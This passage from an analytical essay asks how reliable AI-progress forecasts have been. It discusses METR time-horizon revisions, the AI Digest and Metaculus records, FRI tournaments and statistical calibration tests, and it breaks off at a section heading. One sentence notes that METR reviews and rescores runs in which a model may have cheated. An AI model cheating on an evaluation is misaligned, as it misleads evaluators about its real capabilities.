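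The conversion can also depend on the scale the analyst uses for the scores. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.976 on the log-odds scale, where a score p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), but 1.312 on the percentage scale. The log-odds slope suggests that only the difficulty shifted, while the percentage slope suggests a change in how quickly scores rise. Since MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and answer options, neither slope proves that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

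### Corrections and changes in elicitation

An organisation can also revise an old result without changing the tasks. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped function. Until March 2026 the fitting procedure also penalised high values of β, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A correction of that size would reduce a horizon from 15 hours to 12, so a forecast that a model would exceed 13 hours would change from right to wrong.

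Other reasonable choices have larger effects. METR's horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes with only the private ones. Almost all the difference came from better results on a few public machine learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on. Fitting alternative curves lowers the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

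With this curve, solving more tasks can even lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve much steeper. METR says that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. It considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

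Elicitation also changes between versions. For the new version, METR replaced Vivaria, the software it used to run evaluations, with Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, this lowered the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, but paired tests showed that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did better with Vivaria. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the change of software. That seems right, since the three models it ran on the new tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect had very similar horizons.

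METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators now choose an agent setup for each model after trying it on a small set of development tasks. They also review runs in which the model may have cheated, and rescore them if necessary. This probably gives a better estimate of what each model can do, but the difference between two rounds can then include changes in the evaluators' methods as well as progress in AI.

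Some new results are too high for the existing tasks to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a forecaster's interval runs from 20 to 40 hours, neither a measurement of 18 hours nor one of 30 hours can establish whether she was right.

### How few sources the record depends on

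Older rounds add less independent evidence if they come from the same source as the new ones. Costa collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. To find the effective number of sources, Costa added up the squares of the sources' shares and took the reciprocal:

effective number of sources = 1 / Σ(shareᵢ²) = 1 / 0.542 = 1.85

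The record contained 16 sources, but it was about as concentrated as a record with two sources of equal size. For example, if METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks, that error could affect every recent model it measured. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks it probably overestimated the length of most of the longest tasks.

The 73% figure describes Costa's collection rather than the whole field. Costa selected 62 systems partly to relate time horizons to training computation, so we should expect METR to account for a large share. A collection built around mathematics benchmarks would depend more on other organisations.

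The original plan failed because only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training computation. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no computation estimate, including all those from 2026. Three of the six forecasting methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested start from training computation. Analysts can still backtest such methods on older models, but they can't easily use them to forecast today's leading ones.

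None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon. But METR's update log shows that it added several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, before version 1.1. The switch to version 1.1 therefore probably removed some of the overlap that a longer record would need.

### A longer record or a more comparable one?

Whether old rounds help depends on how large the conversion error is. Suppose a forecaster has two rounds on the current version of a benchmark and three on an older one, and wants to estimate her average error. As in the earlier examples, the error shared by all tasks has a standard deviation of 6 points a year, and there are enough tasks for other errors to average out. Converting the old results adds a linking error with standard deviation L. All three old rounds use the same conversion, so they share the same linking error, and their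 average has a variance of

36 / 3 + L²

The table shows the standard error of her average error for different ways of using the old rounds.

| Linking error (L) | Two current rounds only | All five rounds, equally weighted | All five rounds, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 points | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 points | 4.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

If the linking error, L, is above about 5.5 points, giving every round equal weight is worse than discarding the old ones. With the best weights, old rounds never make the estimate worse, but their value falls quickly as L grows. Together, the three old rounds add about as much information as one current round if L is 5 points, and about a third as much if L is 10. The best weights depend on L, which an analyst with seven linking systems can estimate only roughly.

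Old live forecasts can avoid this problem if someone resolved them on the version they were about. A hit on METR's old version still counts as a hit, and PIT values have no units, so an analyst can combine them across versions without converting scores. The analyst still has to assume that the forecaster's past and future errors are exchangeable, which is doubtful if the forecaster has changed methods or AI progress has become harder to predict. The organisation that runs the benchmark also has to keep running the old version until the forecasts resolve. METR's published results for version 1.0 stop in November 2025, so a forecast about that version for the end of 2026 may never resolve.

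A backtest contains no live forecasts, because the analyst computes them all after the outcomes are known. It is therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a method's intervals miss too often even though its designer knew the outcomes, there is little reason to expect it to do better next year. If the intervals contain the outcomes, the designer's hindsight may explain why, and only a forecast made before the next round can rule that out.

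## What do the published track records of AI forecasts show?

Several organisations have asked people to forecast AI progress and later compared the forecasts with what happened. Because the forecasts were made in advance, hindsight couldn't bias them as it can in a backtest. But each record covers only a few years, and most summaries report how close the median forecast came, which doesn't show whether the forecasters' probabilities or intervals were calibrated.

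### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey from AI Digest, which had recruited most of them through the social network X and its own AI newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress. Epoch AI analysed the answers a year later.

Forecasters could also give an 80% interval for each number. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

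| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
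| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share of intervals for that benchmark may still be based on the lower figure.

The median FrontierMath forecast was only 0.7 points off the final result, but this was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score raised the best result from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors partly cancelled out. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests gave o3 less than 19%. That difference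 is several times larger than the median forecast's error.

On Cybench, many forecasters expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on it might look dangerous. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was too low: $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

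Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. But if the events were independent and the probabilities correct, all three would happen 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about calibration.

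AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. If it follows the same calendar, some of its questions will stay open until at least the end of December 2026, and until then this record will have one completed round.

### Why 421 forecasters don't make 421 tests

If all 132 people who gave a FrontierMath interval had chosen 30% to 50%, every interval would have been a hit at a result of 40.7% and a miss at 55%. Neither hit rate would measure how often such intervals contain the result, because there was only one result. The actual hit rate was 76.5%, rather than 0% or 100%, because people gave different intervals.

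Of the 906 intervals in the table, 702 (77.5%) contained the result. If the intervals were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points. If we instead treat each of the seven questions as one observation, the average is 76.7%, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 87%. This range is compatible with both good calibration and intervals that are clearly too narrow. Even this range assumes that the questions were independent, although they all depended on AI progress in 2025.

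The survey also has too few questions to test forecasters individually. Someone who gave all seven intervals would need at least four misses before a test at the 5% level rejected 80% coverage. A forecaster whose true coverage was only 60% would miss four or more 29% of the time.

We can estimate how closely forecasters' errors are related from how much they disagree. Let y be the result, m the average forecast and xᵢ the forecast of person i. Her error is

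y − xᵢ = (y − m) − (xᵢ − m)

Each person's error on a question is the sum of a part that all forecasters share and a part specific to that person. If the shared part has variance V across questions, and forecasts vary between people with variance B, the correlation between two people's errors on the same question is V / (V + B).

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a rough value for B. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to survey AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. If the average forecast misses by about as much as one expert's own uncertainty would suggest,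 V equals B and the correlation is 0.5. Any number of experts forecasting one outcome would then be equivalent to at most two independent experts.

The same finding suggests, before any of the questions resolve, that individual experts are overconfident. The average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the average forecast plus B. If individuals were calibrated, it would also equal their own stated variance, which is about B, so the average forecast would have to be exactly right every time. If the average forecast misses by as much as assumed above, and the forecasts are normal distributions, individual 80% intervals would contain the result only about 64% of the time. This argument treats both halves of the variation as variances, and the shares are approximate, so it is better evidence that individuals are overconfident than of how overconfident they are.

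Asking many people improves the median forecast because some of their mistakes cancel out. It also lets an organiser compare forecasters on the same questions. AI Digest's forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

### Metaculus's AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of all its resolved AI questions. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. The questions resolved at different times, so they don't divide neatly into rounds, but they cover many more separate outcomes than the AI Digest survey.

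The Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of users' forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. On numerical questions, its average CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The forecasts beat both baselines, so they contained useful information, but a forecaster can beat these baselines and still be badly calibrated.

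Metaculus checked calibration by simulating outcomes for the yes-or-no questions from the stated probabilities. The simulated score was worse than the real score of 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, so the real score was ordinary for a calibrated forecaster. Metaculus said it lacked the data to show either good or bad calibration. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent, which is more reasonable here than for a set of benchmarks because the questions ranged from AI capabilities to export bans and company funding.

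Numerical forecasts showed signs of overconfidence. A reader discussing the analysis noticed that the Metaculus Prediction, a more sophisticated combination of forecasts, did worse than the simple median on these questions. Metaculus replied that the median was overconfident on the worst questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by pushing forecasts further towards the extremes. The worst questions are weak evidence by themselves, since any forecaster looks overconfident on the questions that went most wrong.

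Better evidence comes from a separate Metaculus tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five such results should fall below the 10th percentile. If just 20 independent questions had results below the median, a calibrated forecaster would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing most of them fall below the 10th percentile. The true number of independent cases is probably smaller, because many questions counted research papers or measured computing power over the same period. But the pattern is still the clearest sign of overconfidence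 in any of these records.

Prieto found no overall bias in either direction. The test used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which with 69 outcomes has to exceed about 0.16 to be significant. Forecasts that were too low by 0.4 standard deviations would produce a gap of about that size in the long run, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias. Errors in different categories also cancelled out, since forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

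Forecasts from AI safety experts and leading Metaculus users showed no bias on the 34 resolved questions in an earlier Metaculus series. The 23 yes-or-no forecasts gave very weak evidence of underconfidence. The overconfidence in the later tournament therefore isn't a general feature of AI forecasts.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panels

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of the 38 concerned subjects other than AI, such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*,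 gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual results on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

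Suppose these probabilities are the chances of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the outcomes were as closely related as possible, the chance of all four would equal the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. All four depended on progress in language models over the same three years, so assuming independence greatly overstates the case against the superforecasters. Their probabilities still look too low, while one surprising period could plausibly explain the experts' errors.

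The same people weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

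LEAP has produced few final results so far. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 14% forecast meant about two solved problems and the result was five. As an estimate of performance on similar problems, the 33% score has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the error is much less certain than it appears from the percentages.

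In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about AI and the risk of epidemics. The institute reports that most of the experts expected AI systems to cross one important capability threshold no earlier than 2030, but that the systems had already crossed it in early 2025. The error was large, but it was again a single outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. Its monthly surveys will provide dozens of sets of forecasts, but they will cover only three years of AI progress, and most of the surprises that affect one month's forecasts will also affect the next month's.

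### "AI 2027" and Todd's comparison

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate its own research and then transform the world. Readers can compare its pace with events but cannot check its calibration, because it does not give a probability for each step.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an AI Futures Project update estimating that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the project's own scenario. After 18 months, that puts the world about two to five months behind. The project was assessing its own forecast, and its single figure for overall pace depends on how much weight it gave each comparison. Revenue grew faster than the project expected. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was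 earning about $65 billion.

The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. Even if their beliefs were exactly right, the world would lag behind the scenario more often than not, so a modest lag isn't evidence that they were too optimistic.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over roughly 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. Todd also graded five formal forecasts of his own. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Three of the five forecasts were within his intervals or on course to be, and the other two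 were too low. Five forecasts over one and a half years can't establish much about his calibration, and he both chose what to compare and did the grading himself.

He says company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. That seems generous, since taking 18 months instead of six is an error of a factor of three, and AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue by a factor of two.

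### Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress?

Taken together, the recent records seem to show that forecasters expect too little progress. Older records are less consistent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, summarised by Prieto, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

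Forecasts for the next few years erred in the other direction. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and her co-author Kelsey Piper wrote that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. A contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021 had given an early sign of this. Within a year, the best score on MATH was far above what the contest's forecasters had expected.

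| Record | Period | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 352 researchers | 2016 to about 2022 | About right |
| Metaculus AI questions | Up to July 2021 | Possibly too optimistic |
| Metaculus tournament | Up to June 2023 | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and papers |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 to mid-2025 | Too low on all four measures of AI progress |
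| AI Digest survey | 2025 | Too low on four of five benchmarks |
| LEAP forecasts for 2026 | Late 2025 onwards | Too low where the answer is already known |

The last four records all suggest that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but only three of them cover separate periods (the years up to mid-2023, 2025, and 2026). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers the gap between the first two periods but overlaps with both. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three separate periods would still all show errors in the same direction one time in four.

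Even errors from periods that don't overlap may share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, a single change of pace could explain their errors in both 2025 and 2026. Forecasters may also be adjusting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

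The timing of a comparison can also exaggerate underestimation. The best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall, so a December 2026 forecast that is too low may be proved wrong by October, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Suppose 10 of 20 such forecasts will turn out too low and 10 too high. If scores have passed six of the low ones by October, a tally of settled forecasts would include only those six, all too low.

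Forecasts of distant dates have the same problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet validated the result. If they do, the median forecast will have been almost 30 years too late. But it is too early for any forecast with a median of 2054 to have proved too optimistic. A fair test would include every forecast from the same survey and account for those that are still open.

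The choice of questions also matters. Benchmarks measure skills that developers are actively trying to improve, and many start with scores near zero, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too high. The same groups overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and public concern about AI. Revenue is an exception, since forecasters greatly underestimated it even though it is an economic outcome and not a benchmark.

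Grading bold public claims gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site, deliberately selects striking predictions about AI and grades them. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were too optimistic, including claims that AI would replace radiologists by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Given how the site selects predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't measure how accurate ordinary forecasters are, but it does show how easily the choice of predictions can determine the result.

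The records therefore support only the claim that most groups' median forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low since about 2021. They don't show that this will continue or that people underestimate AI's effects in general.

### From short-term questions to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecast of its arrival has resolved. They argue that someone can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions, such as whether a model will exceed 90% on the MMLU benchmark by a given year, but badly calibrated on vague long-term ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or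 from earlier predictions that had failed.

Predicting short-term progress in AI requires different knowledge from predicting when AGI will arrive. Suppose a general measure of AI capability rises by 15 points a year and a forecaster predicts this correctly every time. AGI is two years away if it requires 30 more points, but ten years away if it requires 150. Her record shows that she understands the pace of progress, but it is not evidence of how many more points AGI requires. People also define AGI differently, so even two forecasters who expect the same progress could give different dates.

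The little evidence on whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term forecasts is mixed. Prieto found that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament didn't change with the time between a question closing and its resolution, but most of the comparison was between horizons of less than a year and about two years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate participants therefore don't agree on a long-term view that others could adopt. Short-term skill could still carry over, because nobody knows yet which long-term views are right.

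Forecasts made by AI systems offer a comparison because their outcomes are known sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that these systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. They did significantly worse, so their skill didn't fully carry over even to another kind of short-term question.

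The next large set of results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' probability by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust on later dates.

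## How should a forecaster with a short record test, correct and report its reliability?

No published record is long enough to show that a forecaster is calibrated, but people still have to decide how much to rely on the next forecasts. They can estimate the forecaster's coverage, test it as each round resolves, adjust the forecasts, or compare them with a simple rule. They can do all of these with four rounds, as long as they don't count every task as a separate test.

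### Estimating true coverage

A Bayesian estimate combines the record with what we believed beforehand. We can write the prior belief about true coverage as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which carries about as much information as a record of a hits and b misses. After h more hits and m more misses, the belief becomes Beta(a + h, b + m), with

- mean = (a + h) / (a + b + h + m)
- variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + h + m + 1)

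Suppose we suspect that the forecaster in the running example is overconfident, so we start with a Beta(7, 3) prior, which has a mean of 70%. If her 100 outcomes are independent, her 90 hits and 10 misses give Beta(97, 13), which puts her coverage at 88% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If ρ is 0.3, the outcomes carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, so we scale the record down to 10.8 hits and 1.2 misses. The estimate falls to 81% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the probability that her true coverage is below 80% rises from about 1% to about 40%.

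The prior hardly matters with 100 independent outcomes, but it matters a lot with 12.

| Prior | Estimate from 100 independent outcomes | Estimate if they count as 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.06 |
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.09 |

Two people who disagree about the forecaster at the start could therefore still reasonably disagree after four years. Publishing the estimate for several priors lets readers see this.

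Scaling the record down is an approximation, because it ignores how the misses are spread across years. A fuller model gives each year its own coverage, drawn from a beta distribution around the long-run average. Under this model, with ρ fixed at 0.3, the record favours a long-run coverage of 90% over 70% by about 22 to one if all ten misses fall in one year. If they fall two or three to a year, the record favours 70% by about two to one. Scaling down gives four or five to one in favour of 90% in both cases.

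The surprising second result follows from the value of ρ. When ρ is 0.3, a forecaster with 90% coverage should have hardly any misses in most years and a great many in an occasional year, so four years with a moderate number of misses fit 90% coverage poorly. Such a record more naturally suggests that ρ is below 0.3. An analyst can estimate ρ and coverage together, but with four rounds the answer will also depend heavily on the prior for ρ.

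### Testing by betting

Testing again after each new outcome raises the chance of rejecting a reliable forecaster. If an analyst applied the 5% binomial test after each of the first 20 independent outcomes, she would have about a 9% chance of rejecting a forecaster with exactly 90% coverage at least once. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem by using e-values, which let her check the results at any time.

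An e-value is the payoff from a bet of one unit against a hypothesis. The bet has to be fair or worse, meaning that its expected payoff is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. To test whether 90% intervals really have 90% coverage, we can bet that they have 70%:

- A hit multiplies the stake by 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78.
- A miss multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3.

If coverage is 90%, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. We reinvest everything in each round and reject the forecaster's claim if the stake ever reaches 20. A calibrated forecaster has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, however many rounds we watch.

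If coverage is really 70%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.7 × ln(0.78) + 0.3 × ln(3), or 0.154 per round. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) proves that the average wait to reach a target is at least the logarithm of the target divided by this growth rate. For a target of 20, that minimum is ln(20) / 0.154, or 19.5 rounds with one outcome each. The actual average is about 22, because the last miss usually overshoots 20.

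We can multiply the payoffs from successive rounds because we place each bet after seeing the earlier results. If the forecaster is calibrated given those results, each new bet is fair when we make it, and so is the whole sequence. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that resolve together, because we bet on all of them before seeing any of their results. Suppose all 25 tasks in a round always hit or miss together. Multiplying their payoffs would be unfair to a calibrated forecaster, because a bet against her would have a 10% chance each year of turning one unit into 3²⁵, or about 847 billion.

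Averaging the 25 payoffs solves this. Vovk and Wang (2019) point out in *E-values* that an average of fair bets is fair however the bets depend on each other. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other rule that treats all the bets alike can give stronger evidence. In the running example, a year with 15 hits and 10 misses has an average payoff of (15 × 0.78 + 10 × 3) / 25, or 1.67, and a year with no misses has an average payoff of 0.78. If all ten misses fell in one year, the stake after four rounds would be 0.78³ × 1.67, or 0.78, which is no evidence against her.

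This safety makes the test slower. If 30% of the forecaster's intervals missed every year, the average payoff would be 1.44 per round, and the stake would take nine years to reach 20. Treating the tasks as independent would typically get it to 20 in one year. A bolder bet, paying 10 for a miss and nothing for a hit, would take three years, but a single year without misses would lose the whole stake.

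Arnold and colleagues designed their method for full distributions, so they bet on the PIT value instead of on hits and misses. The payoff is the density at that value of a beta distribution fitted to earlier rounds. Their software makes no bets on the first ten observations, to keep the estimates stable. This is sensible for daily weather forecasts, but someone who forecasts once a year would gain no evidence for a decade.

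With so few rounds, it is better to choose the bet in advance. For example, if we suspect that the forecaster underestimates AI progress, we could use a payoff of twice the PIT value, which averages 1 if the PIT is uniform. Four rounds with a PIT of 0.9 would multiply the stake by 1.8⁴, or 10.5. Even four PITs of 1 would multiply it by only 16, so this bet needs at least five rounds to reach 20.

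Two-year forecasts made annually overlap, so Arnold and colleagues split them into two series of non-overlapping forecasts, multiply the payoffs within each series and average the two products. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), the threshold for forecasts that look h > 1 periods ahead also rises by a factor of e × ln(h), where e ≈ 2.718. For two-year forecasts, it rises from 20 to about 38. Reaching the threshold doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts, so the analyst still has to check the PIT values or the direction of the misses.

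### Correcting forecasts with few data

The Bayesian estimate of the forecaster's coverage is 81%. If errors are normally distributed, raising that to 90% would mean making the intervals about 25% wider. The forecaster's observed coverage was exactly 90%, so the case for widening comes entirely from the prior.

She could instead calculate the correction from her record. She would divide each past error by the standard deviation she had stated for it, take the root mean square of these ratios, and multiply the widths of her next intervals by the result. With 12 independent errors, her corrected 90% intervals would cover the outcome about 87% of the time on average. This is a large improvement if her coverage was 70% before, but slightly worse if she was already calibrated. With only four errors, which is all she has for forecasts of a whole year's average score, the corrected coverage would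 be 82%.

A forecaster who uses her past errors to correct the width of her intervals can allow for the noise in that correction by using Student's t-distribution. Her 90% intervals would then extend 1.78 corrected standard deviations to each side with 12 errors and 2.13 with four, instead of 1.64. She can also apply only part of the correction. Suppose the logarithm of the right correction factor varies around zero across similar forecasters, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If her past errors imply widening by 30%, the best estimate is about 20% with 12 errors and about 12% with four.

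Yes-or-no forecasts need a different correction. A common one, called Platt scaling, replaces a stated probability p with

σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) is p on the log-odds scale and σ converts the result back to a probability. A slope a below 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and b moves them all up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, 90% becomes 75%. But a short record determines the slope very poorly. If a calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts spread evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.46. She could easily get 0.5 by chance and ruin good forecasts by "correcting" them.

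More flexible methods overfit even more easily. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression, which uses the same bin-merging algorithm as CORP. It used both methods to correct the output of boosted decision trees, a type of machine learning model, on eight problems with between 32 and 8,192 calibration cases. Platt scaling worked better with fewer than about 2,000 cases. Correction improved the trees' probabilities even with very small calibration sets, but those probabilities were severely and consistently distorted. A forecaster with milder distortion has less to gain from correction but faces the same noise.

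Platt scaling also has a safeguard for small samples. If three events in the calibration set happened, the method fits the curve as if each had happened with probability 4/5 instead of 1. Without this, a short run of successes could push the corrected probabilities towards certainty.

Another correction, limiting how close forecasts get to 0 or 1, needs no track record. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider the case where a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster gets the best expected log score by keeping its forecasts between 2η / (1 + 2η) and 1 / (1 + 2η). With errors in 2% of outcomes, the limits are about 4% and 96%. This is relevant to AI forecasts because organisations sometimes revise published benchmark results.

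### Borrowing strength across question types

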